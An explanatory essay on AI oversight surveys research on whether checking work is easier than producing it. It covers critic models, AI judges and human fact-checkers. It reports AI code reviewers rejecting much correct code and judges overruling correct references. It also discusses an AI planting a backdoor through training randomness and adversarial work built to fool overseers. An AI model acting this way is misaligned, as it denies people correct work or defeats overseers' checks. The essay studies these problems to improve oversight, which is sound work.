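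A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this result as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and says researchers have considered it a warm-up for that problem since the late 1970s. The proofs are consistent with the belief that finding an answer is harder than checking one, but they don't settle whether P equals NP.

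### Leike's case

An overseer's tasks are seldom as exact as these puzzles, but Leike thinks evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. He gives several examples in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Spectators can tell who is ahead in a chess or football match even if they could never play at that level. Shoppers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one. Employers spend much less time judging their employees' work than the employees spend doing it. Leike hopes the same will be true of AI safety research, so that people can evaluate such research when AI systems do it.

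He also gives figures from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that has tested its reviewing by sending some papers to two separate committees. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting the most highly rated ones.

The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. At the same acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that the second committee would accept only 54% of the papers that the first accepted. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, and reviewing the papers took about 1% of the time spent writing them. But two committees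 can also agree on a mistake, as the fingerprint examiners did in the Mayfield case. Leike claims only that the figures support his principle for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

He also names exceptions. It is easier to write your signature than to judge whether a squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

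Work designed to deceive may also be much harder to evaluate than honest work. Leike's example is an AI system that plants a backdoor, a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour, in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who does not know this trick would miss the flaw in the training code. And if code might be dangerous, the reviewer cannot just run it to see what it does. Leike suggests that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

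Anyone with the key to an encrypted picture of a dog can decrypt it and see the dog, so checking is a problem only if the maker withholds the key. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* gives a similar example. If someone tells you that 13,717,421 is the product of two smaller numbers, you may not know whether to believe them, but if they say the numbers are 3,607 and 3,803, you can check with a calculator. Someone who made the number by multiplying those two already has the factors, which are the witness, and can easily share them. A malicious programmer also knows where the backdoor is, but has a strong incentive to hide it.

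### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that people get the intuition that checking is easier than finding from a biased sample of problems. Computer scientists define NP to include only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the ease of checking in NP says little about problems in general. Wentworth suspected that everyday examples have the same bias, since people prefer to outsource work they can evaluate.

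One of Leike's own examples supports this suspicion. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need laboratory equipment to find out what the pills contain, and he notes that low-quality products often flood such markets. Smartphones have to be fairly good because people can judge them, but people may also buy products they cannot judge and get bad ones.

Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Writing one is trivial, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops. But no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. If a program halts, running it will eventually show this, but while it is still running, the observer may not know whether it is slow or will never stop.

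The comparison isn't quite fair, because the writer can choose any program that halts, while the checker must handle any program it is given. If the writer submits a program that prints "hello", checking that it halts is trivial too.

A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that an overseer who asks for a program that halts can reject any program she cannot judge and ask for another. Similarly, someone who wanted a pile of sand more than six inches tall and got one of 6.000001 inches could ask for a taller pile instead of looking for a more precise ruler.

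Many websites make checking easier by restricting what users can submit. It is hard to verify that a piece of HTML, the code of web pages, is harmless, so these sites make users write in a simpler, much more limited format. Users lose some freedom, but the site no longer has to examine arbitrary code.

Asking again works if the overseer knows when she has failed to verify something. Wentworth replied that an adversary would look for work that fools her, and she would accept it without asking again. Repeated requests also give a misleading submission more chances to get through. Suppose that 18% of submissions are sound and easy to verify, 2% contain a flaw that the overseer overlooks, and she rejects the other 80%. She will accept something after five attempts on average, but it will be flawed 10% of the time, though only 2% of submissions contain such a flaw.

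The commenter also argued that an overseer could get help from other AI systems. As in Leike's example of the bug, they could search for security flaws, and she would only have to confirm the ones they reported. The commenter had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Once someone pointed out the trick, even laypeople could recognise it fairly quickly.

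Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, because people would rarely notice flaws that are hard to confirm, even if such flaws were common. The commenter answered that someone who claims to have found a security flaw can prove it by attacking the system. This is a good answer for software, but an overseer may have no equivalent test for a flaw in a plan or a philosophical argument.

Another participant raised the more basic problem that an overseer could fix every flaw an AI system reports and still have no reason to believe the code is safe when the reports stop. She can confirm that each reported flaw exists, but to know that the code is safe she would have to confirm that no others remain.

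Leike's principle therefore holds up well for claims that come with a witness, even when the system that produced the witness is untrustworthy. Wentworth's objection is strongest when the overseer needs to know that nothing is wrong. She can sometimes avoid needing to know this by accepting only simple work, as the websites do, but not if she has to judge an existing AI system that is too complicated to understand.

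### Wei's conditions for easy checking

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that the gap in effort between checking an answer and finding one varies greatly between tasks. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

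Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training AI. He says that all five hold for fitting 11 hexagons of the same size into the smallest possible larger hexagon, a problem that Google's system AlphaEvolve worked on. The table compares that problem with his diet.

| Condition | Packing hexagons | The bison and broccoli diet |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Yes, a smaller outer hexagon is better | Only partly, since people value different health benefits |
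| Checking one solution takes seconds | Yes | No, a trial takes years |
| Many solutions can go through checking at once | Yes, on many computers | Only with many more volunteers |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes, geometry gives an exact answer | Less closely, since people differ and may not keep to the diet |
| Solutions can receive graded scores | Yes, by size | Yes, for example by blood pressure |

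Wei concludes from these conditions that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this the verifier's law. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A fast and accurate check allows more attempts and gives better guidance after each one. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, while its progress on other tasks will be more uneven.

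His main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks. But he acknowledges that a benchmark is unlikely to become popular if it is hard to score. The record therefore shows that AI does well on tasks that are easy to check, but not how much worse it does on others. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a more striking example in his favour, because Anthropic had the result formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

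Even the hexagon problem is only partly easy to check. A computer can confirm that 11 hexagons fit into a given outer hexagon and that the outer hexagon is smaller than the previous record. It cannot confirm from the arrangement alone that no smaller outer hexagon is possible. AlphaEvolve can improve on a record without that proof, because an improvement requires only a better example.

Wei also notes that preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, a teacher can mark a competition problem at a glance, and with good test cases, a programmer can assess code without reading it. But someone must first write the key or the tests, and the check can be no better than they are. Laypeople can see whether photos load on a website like Instagram, but not whether a stranger could read their private messages, so Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify that such a site works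 properly is only partly right.

### Measuring the gap in web research

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, measured how much work AI agents do to find an answer and to check one. They used BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. One question asks for a 1992 video game and gives clues about others in the same series, such as that the fifth was the first to have a Chinese dub. An agent that starts with the clues has thousands of games to consider, while an agent that starts with a title can look up each clue. Even checking that the fifth game was the first with a Chinese dub is easy, because it only requires ruling out a dub for the four earlier games.

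The researchers counted how often each agent called its search tool. The table also gives results for BrowseComp-zh, a Chinese version, and GAIA, a test for general AI assistants.

| Average tool calls to find / to check | BrowseComp | GAIA | BrowseComp-zh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 / 18.0 | 17.4 / 10.6 | 48.3 / 9.0 |
| K2 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 6.2 / 5.8 | 38.2 / 6.3 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 / 11.3 | 9.7 / 7.9 | 18.8 / 9.7 |

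On BrowseComp, GLM-4.5 needed about four times as many calls to find an answer as to check one, while K2 needed almost the same number for both on GAIA. When an agent can find an answer in six calls, checking one instead can save only a few. The researchers concluded that the gap between finding and checking grows with the difficulty of the task.

These counts measure effort, not accuracy, so a careless checker that accepted everything after one call would look very efficient. The researchers also tested whether checking improved the answers. When GLM-4.5 answered each BrowseComp question eight times, its most common answer was right for 35.7% of the questions. Increasing this to 32 attempts raised the figure to 40.8% and took about 560 more tool calls. When the model instead checked its eight answers and gave more weight to those it rated more likely to be correct, the figure rose to 45%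 with about 100 more calls.

The checks still missed many right answers. K2 found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for about 34% of the questions, but its most common answer was right for only about 12%. Choosing the answer with the highest check score instead raised this to 23%. For many of the remaining questions, the right answer was among the candidates, but the checker gave a wrong one a higher score.

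Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a more extreme gap. They trained small language models to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Given one right route and one wrong one, the models preferred the right one in 98–99% of new cases. But the models that scored 99% produced no right routes when asked to generate them. A model can therefore learn to check answers without learning to find them. The models still checked less reliably than a simple program, which could follow each route and never make a mistake.

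### Recognising a fact and recalling it

A language model may also confirm a fact that it cannot state when asked. Similarly, the lawyers who searched for documents with STAIRS could recognise a relevant document but not recall its words. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes this factual gap from the computational gap in problems like the dormitory puzzle. When a model checks a fact from memory, it has no witness to examine, and its verdict depends on what it learned in training.

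The researchers invented 150 facts so that they could control what the models had learned. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. The models learned to confirm the facts before they could supply the answers. After further training on unrelated facts, they lost much of their ability to supply the answers, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

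The researchers then changed the answers and continued training. The models began to give the new answers, but when asked to check an answer, they accepted both the new and the old ones. No training sentence had stated that the old answers were now wrong. An overseer who only asked the model to confirm an outdated fact would get a yes and might never learn that the answer had changed.

Commercial models made a similar mistake with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The researchers asked them whether a song had held a certain rank in a given week. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song that had held that rank the week before or after than one picked at random from the top ten.

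Davidson and colleagues also asked GPT 5.4 about the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right, the model will therefore accept only her answer about 70% of the time, only Bob's about 2%, and both or neither the rest of the time.

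The comparison makes checking look easier than it is, because a model that knows nothing about basketball can get half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing but will almost never guess an exact score. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the accuracy a checker would get by always giving the more likely verdict. With equal numbers of right and wrong scores, that baseline is 50%, so GPT 5.4's average accuracy of 84% is 34 points above it.

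The model also could not reliably find the score by checking every possibility. If 200 final scores are plausible for a game and the model checks each with the same error rates, it will accept the right score 80% of the time and will also accept about 24 wrong ones.

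## How well do people and AI judges check when they are told what to look at?

An AI model can search a piece of work for flaws and give each one to a person to check, as in Leike's example of the bug. Researchers call a model in this role a critic and its comments a critique.

A critic can report flaws that don't exist and miss real ones. Suppose a program has 12 bugs, and the critic reports 10 flaws, of which 7 are real and 3 are invented. A perfect checker would reject the 3 invented flaws and keep the 7 real ones, but she wouldn't learn about the other 5 bugs.

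### Finding flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested an early version of this arrangement at OpenAI. They trained language models to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They asked paid reviewers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some reviewers worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

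Reviewers with the model's help listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Reviewers working alone found a flaw in 54% of the summaries the model had written, and reviewers with help found one in 78%. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but reviewers also found more serious ones.

A longer list could just mean that reviewers had accepted bad suggestions. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, subtle flaw. The writers recorded the flaw and later judged whether the reviewers' criticisms were valid.

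| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

With the model's help, reviewers made about 70% more invalid criticisms because their lists were longer. The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed, so the help did not make reviewers much more gullible. Even with help, they missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

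The task was also fairly easy, since nobody needed much more than ten minutes for a summary. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the result might not carry over to work that people find hard to evaluate, where an overseer would most need the help.

### What a model can recognise but not explain

A critic can only help with flaws it describes, so Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: generating a good answer, recognising whether an answer is good, and explaining what is wrong with it.

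They measured all three abilities by the quality of the answers each produced. For generation, they took the average quality of a single answer. For recognition, the model wrote two answers and kept the one it rated less likely to contain a flaw. For articulation, the model wrote two answers and a critique of each. People then judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the answer with the less serious flaw was kept.

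Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time. Accuracy rises to 72% when the model rates two answers and picks the better one, but only to 67% when people choose between them using the model's critiques. The 5-point difference suggests that the model's ratings reflect something missing from its critiques, which an overseer relying on the critiques would not learn.

Saunders and colleagues found this kind of gap for summaries and 3-SAT puzzles. The gap for summaries did not shrink as the models grew larger. For addition and a reading comprehension test, choosing answers by critique worked better than choosing them by the model's rating.

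A gap does not prove that a model has noticed a specific flaw and failed to mention it. The researchers point out that a model might recognise a careless author's writing style and rate the summary low for that reason. The comparison also favours critiques, because people discard the invalid ones but nobody corrects the model's ratings.

### Catching bugs in code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested critics on a harder task. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, so the researchers knew of at least one bug that a good review should mention. The median human reviewer had five years of Python experience, and the median human review took about 50 minutes.

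On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The researchers thought this was mainly because people working alone made fewer comments.

The models were more thorough than human reviewers, but they also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints. When human reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews people wrote alone.

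Reviewers often deleted the model's comments or kept them unchanged, but less often added their own, so they acted mainly as a filter. That explains why teams of reviewers and the model reported fewer invented bugs than the model alone but were no more comprehensive, since deleting comments can't recover a bug the model missed.

McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT write longer or shorter critiques, much like moving a threshold. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate, expensive training run for each setting.

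The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, they asked someone to look at the answer again with the critique in hand. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time.

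This comparison does not isolate the benefit of reading a critique, because CriticGPT had chosen which answers people would look at again. But choosing them well is useful too, since there isn't time to review every answer twice. The 24% also means about three quarters of the reported problems were either not real or not serious enough to matter much.

### AI reviewers that reject correct code

Companies now use AI code reviewers routinely, although the PROBE study showed that AI agents can miss most of the bugs in a repository.

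Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models also reject a lot of correct code. They gave five models a description of what a function should do and either correct or buggy code for it, then asked whether the code met the description. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, while the most detailed also asked for an explanation and a corrected version if the answer was no. The table gives results for HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks.

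| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | Correct code rejected: explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted: verdict only | Buggy code accepted: explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 73% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 34% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 49% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 84% | 17% | 6.1% |

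Asking for an explanation and a fix made every model in the table stricter. That would be useful if most of the code were buggy, but it is harmful when most of it is correct. Suppose programmers submit 90 correct functions and 10 buggy ones. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o would reject about 24 correct functions and nearly all the buggy ones, so 29% of its rejections would be justified. With the detailed prompt, it would reject about 66 correct functions, and only 13% of its rejections would be justified.

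Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48% of cases, the reason given was that the logic was wrong or incomplete, often without an example of an input on which the code would fail. In another 14%, it was that the code broke a requirement that was not in the description. Some of those rejections may have come from reasonable readings of a vague description, but a model that rejects a quarter of all correct functions is bad at deciding which code to accept.

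Newer models may do better than these five. But with the simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, rejected as much correct code as GPT-4o.

Automated tests can expose many of the invented bugs. Jin and Chen propose running both the original code and the model's corrected version through a set of tests. If the original passes them all, the overseer has little reason to believe the model's complaint. An overseer could get a similar benefit by requiring the critic to supply a failing input with every alleged bug.

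### Comparing with a reference answer

An AI judge can also check much more reliably if someone tells it the right answer. If a student says that 17 times 23 is 391 and the judge has the reference answer 391, it only has to see that the numbers match. Without a reference, it has to do the multiplication itself or guess from how plausible the answer looks. A judge that gets the multiplication wrong may reject a right answer.

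In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked the same judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find errors while varying the evidence it could see. In the first task, it checked answers to questions that each had one correct answer. In the second, it checked individual sentences in news summaries.

The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong items the judge flags and the share of right items it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. "Source" means the background text for a question or the original article for a summary.

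| Evidence the judge had | Answers to questions | Sentences in news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Reference only | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source only | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Source and reference | 0.903 | 0.618 |

For questions, the judge did better with the reference than with the source. Part of that advantage is trivial, because a right answer repeats the reference and the judge will almost always accept it. Kumar and colleagues think it is fairer to compare the share of wrong answers the judge caught, which was 88% with the reference and 85% with the source. They had not planned this experiment in advance, but two repetitions gave almost the same scores.

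For summaries, judges given only the reference did no better than judges given no evidence, and adding the reference to the article removed most of the article's benefit. When a question has one right answer, correct answers rarely differ from the reference, but two good summaries can include different facts. Suppose an article says that a fire started in a kitchen and injured two people, and the reference summary mentions only the injuries. A sentence saying the fire started in the kitchen is true to the article, but a judge that compares it with the reference will find no support for it.

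The judge's mistakes fit this explanation. It flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the article, but 70% when it had both the article and the reference. It seems to have relied mainly on the reference, even though it could have looked up each sentence in the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than finding the relevant passage in a long one, though they did not test this.

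The judge did surprisingly badly when it saw the question and answer but had no evidence. It flagged 54% of the correct answers, compared with only 20% when it saw the answer alone. The question may have led the judge to come up with its own answer and reject any that differed. The two prompts were also worded differently, so the researchers could not be sure of the cause.

A more expensive judge did not make up for missing evidence. Kumar and colleagues had three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, check 1,100 claims with and without reference documents. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

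In another test, a judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. It found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when it had the whole source, and raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge still found almost as many errors.

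### When the judge disagrees with the reference

An AI judge may reject an answer that exactly matches the reference because the judge would have answered the question differently. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct reference answers in four sets of questions with wrong ones and told 13 AI judges to grade by the reference they were given. In one example, the reference and the answer were both "Lando Norris", but the judge marked the answer incorrect.

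On science questions, replacing the reference with a random answer of the same type reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any set of questions. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones, but a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering lost 14 points on the science questions, compared with 49 for the version that doesn't.

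The judges understood the task. A judge's accuracy hardly changed when the wrong reference matched the answer it would have given itself. The judges also followed the reference more often when the question was about something that changes quickly, probably because they had no firm answer of their own.

Better instructions helped GPT-4o only a little. Telling it more firmly to follow the reference reduced its loss on the science questions from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points, apparently because it generated arguments against the reference, but this helped when the wrong reference was plausible.

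An overseer would seldom use a random wrong answer as a reference, so these figures overstate how often the problem would occur in practice. A more realistic case is a reference newer than the judge's training data, such as the name of a champion crowned last week. The judge may reject the right answer because its training data names the previous champion.

Always following the reference would not be ideal either, because answer keys contain mistakes and a judge that notices one could be useful. The judges in this experiment could answer only "correct" or "incorrect", so they could not report that an answer matched a reference that looked wrong. An overseer could ask separately whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reference looks right.

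### Telling the judge how to use a reference

A reference may not help a judge much unless the instructions explain how to use it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models to choose the better of two responses and counted how often the models agreed with human annotators. For most tasks, the reference was a response from GPT-4o, which was more capable than any of the judges.

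| Prompt | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| Detailed prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Reference with little guidance | 74.0% |
| Reference with detailed guidance | 79.1% |

The detailed prompt and the reference each added less than two points alone, but together they added almost seven. The prompt instructed judges to check facts against the reference, see how the reference met the request, and compare how close each response came to doing the same.

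The weakest judges gained the most from references. Mistral 7B went from 47.0%, which is below chance, to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B went only from 85.2% to 85.9%. This is as expected, since a weak judge with a reference from GPT-4o can draw on some of GPT-4o's ability. An overseer judging the most capable model available has no stronger model to supply references. But people can still supply them, and Shi and colleagues found that references edited by people improved even the strongest judges they tested.

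The reference also helped on the one dataset of summaries among the five, raising agreement from 70.2% to 74.5%. This seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues, but their judge was looking for errors in individual sentences, so it could mistake a fact missing from the reference for an invention. Shi and colleagues' judges chose between two whole summaries, and a reference can show them what a good summary looks like even if it doesn't contain every fact a good summary might include.

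The reference also raised the judges' average agreement with one another from 76.6% to 81.4%. As in the Mayfield case, some of that agreement is not independent, because a mistake in the reference could mislead all the judges.

### People checking facts with AI help

People also check differently depending on whether they see the evidence or a model's account of it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which people write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool other players. Some workers had no help, while others saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, or both.

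Workers were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. With the explanation, they also spent about one minute on each claim instead of two and a half, so on these averages it looks like the better tool.

ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of the claims, and the averages don't show how accurate the workers were on those. The table therefore separates the workers' accuracy when ChatGPT was right from their accuracy when it was wrong. Another group saw two explanations from ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, a little like a one-round debate.

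| What workers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, workers who read it did worse than workers who had no help. Many said it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted it. Those who spotted a mistake did so most often by noticing that the explanation contradicted itself.

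The right-hand column matters most for oversight, because a person checks a model in order to catch its mistakes. Someone who accepted every ChatGPT verdict would have been right 78% of the time, while workers given its explanations were right 74% of the time. The workers therefore caught some of ChatGPT's mistakes but introduced more of their own.

The passages were safer, but they didn't make people good at catching ChatGPT's mistakes, since an accuracy of 54% is only slightly better than guessing. The claims ChatGPT got wrong may have been harder than the rest. For almost a fifth of all the claims in the experiment, the search also failed to include all the evidence a reader needed in its ten passages, which limited how well people could check those claims.

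Showing workers both passages and an explanation was no better overall than showing the passages alone, and it took slightly longer. Explanations that argued both sides reduced over-reliance, but workers made more mistakes on claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly, because ChatGPT could also generate persuasive arguments for the wrong side.

Si and colleagues had only 16 workers in each group and used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Later studies have mostly supported their main result. The Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

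In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. Those who saw selected passages did about as well as those who had the full document, and worked faster. People who saw model explanations also decided quickly, but they trusted the explanations too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) reported a different result from an experiment that varied the explanations and evidence shown to 208 online workers evaluating an AI fact-checker. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this study, explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. Participants often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

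The disagreement may be partly due to a difference in design. In Si and colleagues' experiment, only the workers who saw ChatGPT's single explanation also saw its verdict, so the verdict could have caused some of the over-reliance. In the study with 208 workers, everyone evaluated an AI system's answers, so the comparison came closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. If the verdict is the main problem, removing only the explanation would not help much.

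*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same danger for people who rate AI outputs. A rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer and a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would leave little point in having a human rater. One alternative is to divide the cases between people and AI. Jain and colleagues found that choosing between human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence was more accurate than relying on either alone.

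## What happens when an AI system is trained or selected to pass the check?

If a checker accepts one wrong answer in 1,000 and an AI model submits 2,000 independent wrong answers to the same question, the chance that at least one is accepted is 86%. This is the same as the chance of a false alarm in Daugman's search of 2,000 records. Although the checker judges one answer at a time, the model and checker together carry out a search for any answer that passes.

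Developers deliberately search for answers that pass a check. They have a model answer a question many times and keep an answer that passes, or they train the model on the answers that passed. Both methods can produce much better answers, but they also select for wrong answers that the checker mistakenly accepts.

### How many accepted answers are right?

As in the code review, the share of accepted answers that are right depends on the base rate, which here is the share of all the model's answers that are right. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. On questions where 20% of the model's answers are right, 83% of the accepted answers are right. On harder questions, where 1% of its answers are right, only 16% of the accepted answers are.

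Trying again makes the user more likely to get an accepted answer, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be right. On a hard question the checker accepts about 6% of answers, so the model needs 17 attempts on average to get one accepted. Each attempt is a new draw from the same mixture, so the answer that passes still has a 16% chance of being right.

When a set of questions includes both easy and hard ones, repeated attempts make the accepted answers less trustworthy. Suppose a model is given 50 easy questions, where 39% of its attempts are right, and 50 hard questions, where 1% are right. It stops working on a question once the checker accepts an answer.

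| Attempts allowed per question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions without an answer | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 4 | 77 | 83% |
| 4 | 42 | 12 | 46 | 77% |
| No limit | 54 | 46 | 0 | 54% |

The model soon finishes most of the easy questions, so its later attempts are mainly on hard ones, where most accepted answers are wrong. Four attempts per question are better than one if a wrong answer does little harm. But if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, one attempt gives a small net benefit and four give a net loss.

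These figures assume that every wrong answer has the same small chance of passing, but some wrong answers pass every time. If a set of tests doesn't include an empty list, any program that fails only on empty lists will pass, however often the tests are rerun. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers contain a mistake that the checker never detects, and the checker accepts 5% of the rest. The share of accepted answers that are right then falls from 83% to 31% on the first set of questions and from 16% to 2% on the harder ones.

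### Trying again with imperfect tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this problem in programming. They collected at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task from each of several models and used the benchmark's own tests as the checker. They then ran the accepted solutions through a much larger set of hidden tests.

A larger share of the weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One wrong solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other accepted solutions failed on an empty list or took too long on large inputs.

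False accepts limit what repeated attempts can achieve. If 70% of a weak model's accepted solutions are right and a stronger model is right 80% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can never match the stronger one by trying again. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

The researchers also calculated how many attempts were worthwhile if each wrong solution did some harm. When the harm was four times the benefit of a right solution, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in that analysis, even if the attempts cost nothing. For some other models, false accepts increased much more slowly with the number of attempts, and the researchers could not explain why. All these models are old, and current ones would do far better on such simple tasks. But the same kind of limit applies to a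 stronger model on harder tasks if its checker accepts wrong answers.

A developer can raise the ceiling by combining several checkers. If two checkers each accept 5% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of wrong answers pass both. On the hard questions above, requiring both to accept would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 16% to 78%. If the two checkers always make the same mistakes, adding the second doesn't improve the results.

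*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines AI judges and reward models. The best and worst of these checkers differed in accuracy by up to 37.5 points, so averaging their scores gave bad checkers too much influence. With plenty of labelled answers, the researchers could give each checker a suitable weight and gain up to 11.2 points over a plain average. Weaver needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, because it estimates each checker's accuracy mainly from how often the checkers agree.

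When Weaver chose among repeated answers from Llama 3.3 70B, it was right an average of 87.7% of the time across reasoning and mathematics tasks, about as often as o3-mini, a more capable model. Weak checkers can therefore be much more useful together than separately. But Weaver's method assumes that the checkers' mistakes are independent, as people might wrongly have assumed of the fingerprint examiners in the Mayfield case. If several checkers tend to make the same mistake, Weaver could treat their agreement as evidence that a wrong answer is right.

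### Optimising against a learned score

Many checkers give a score instead of a yes or no. A reward model, for instance, learns from comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies what happens when a developer selects answers that such a model scores highly.

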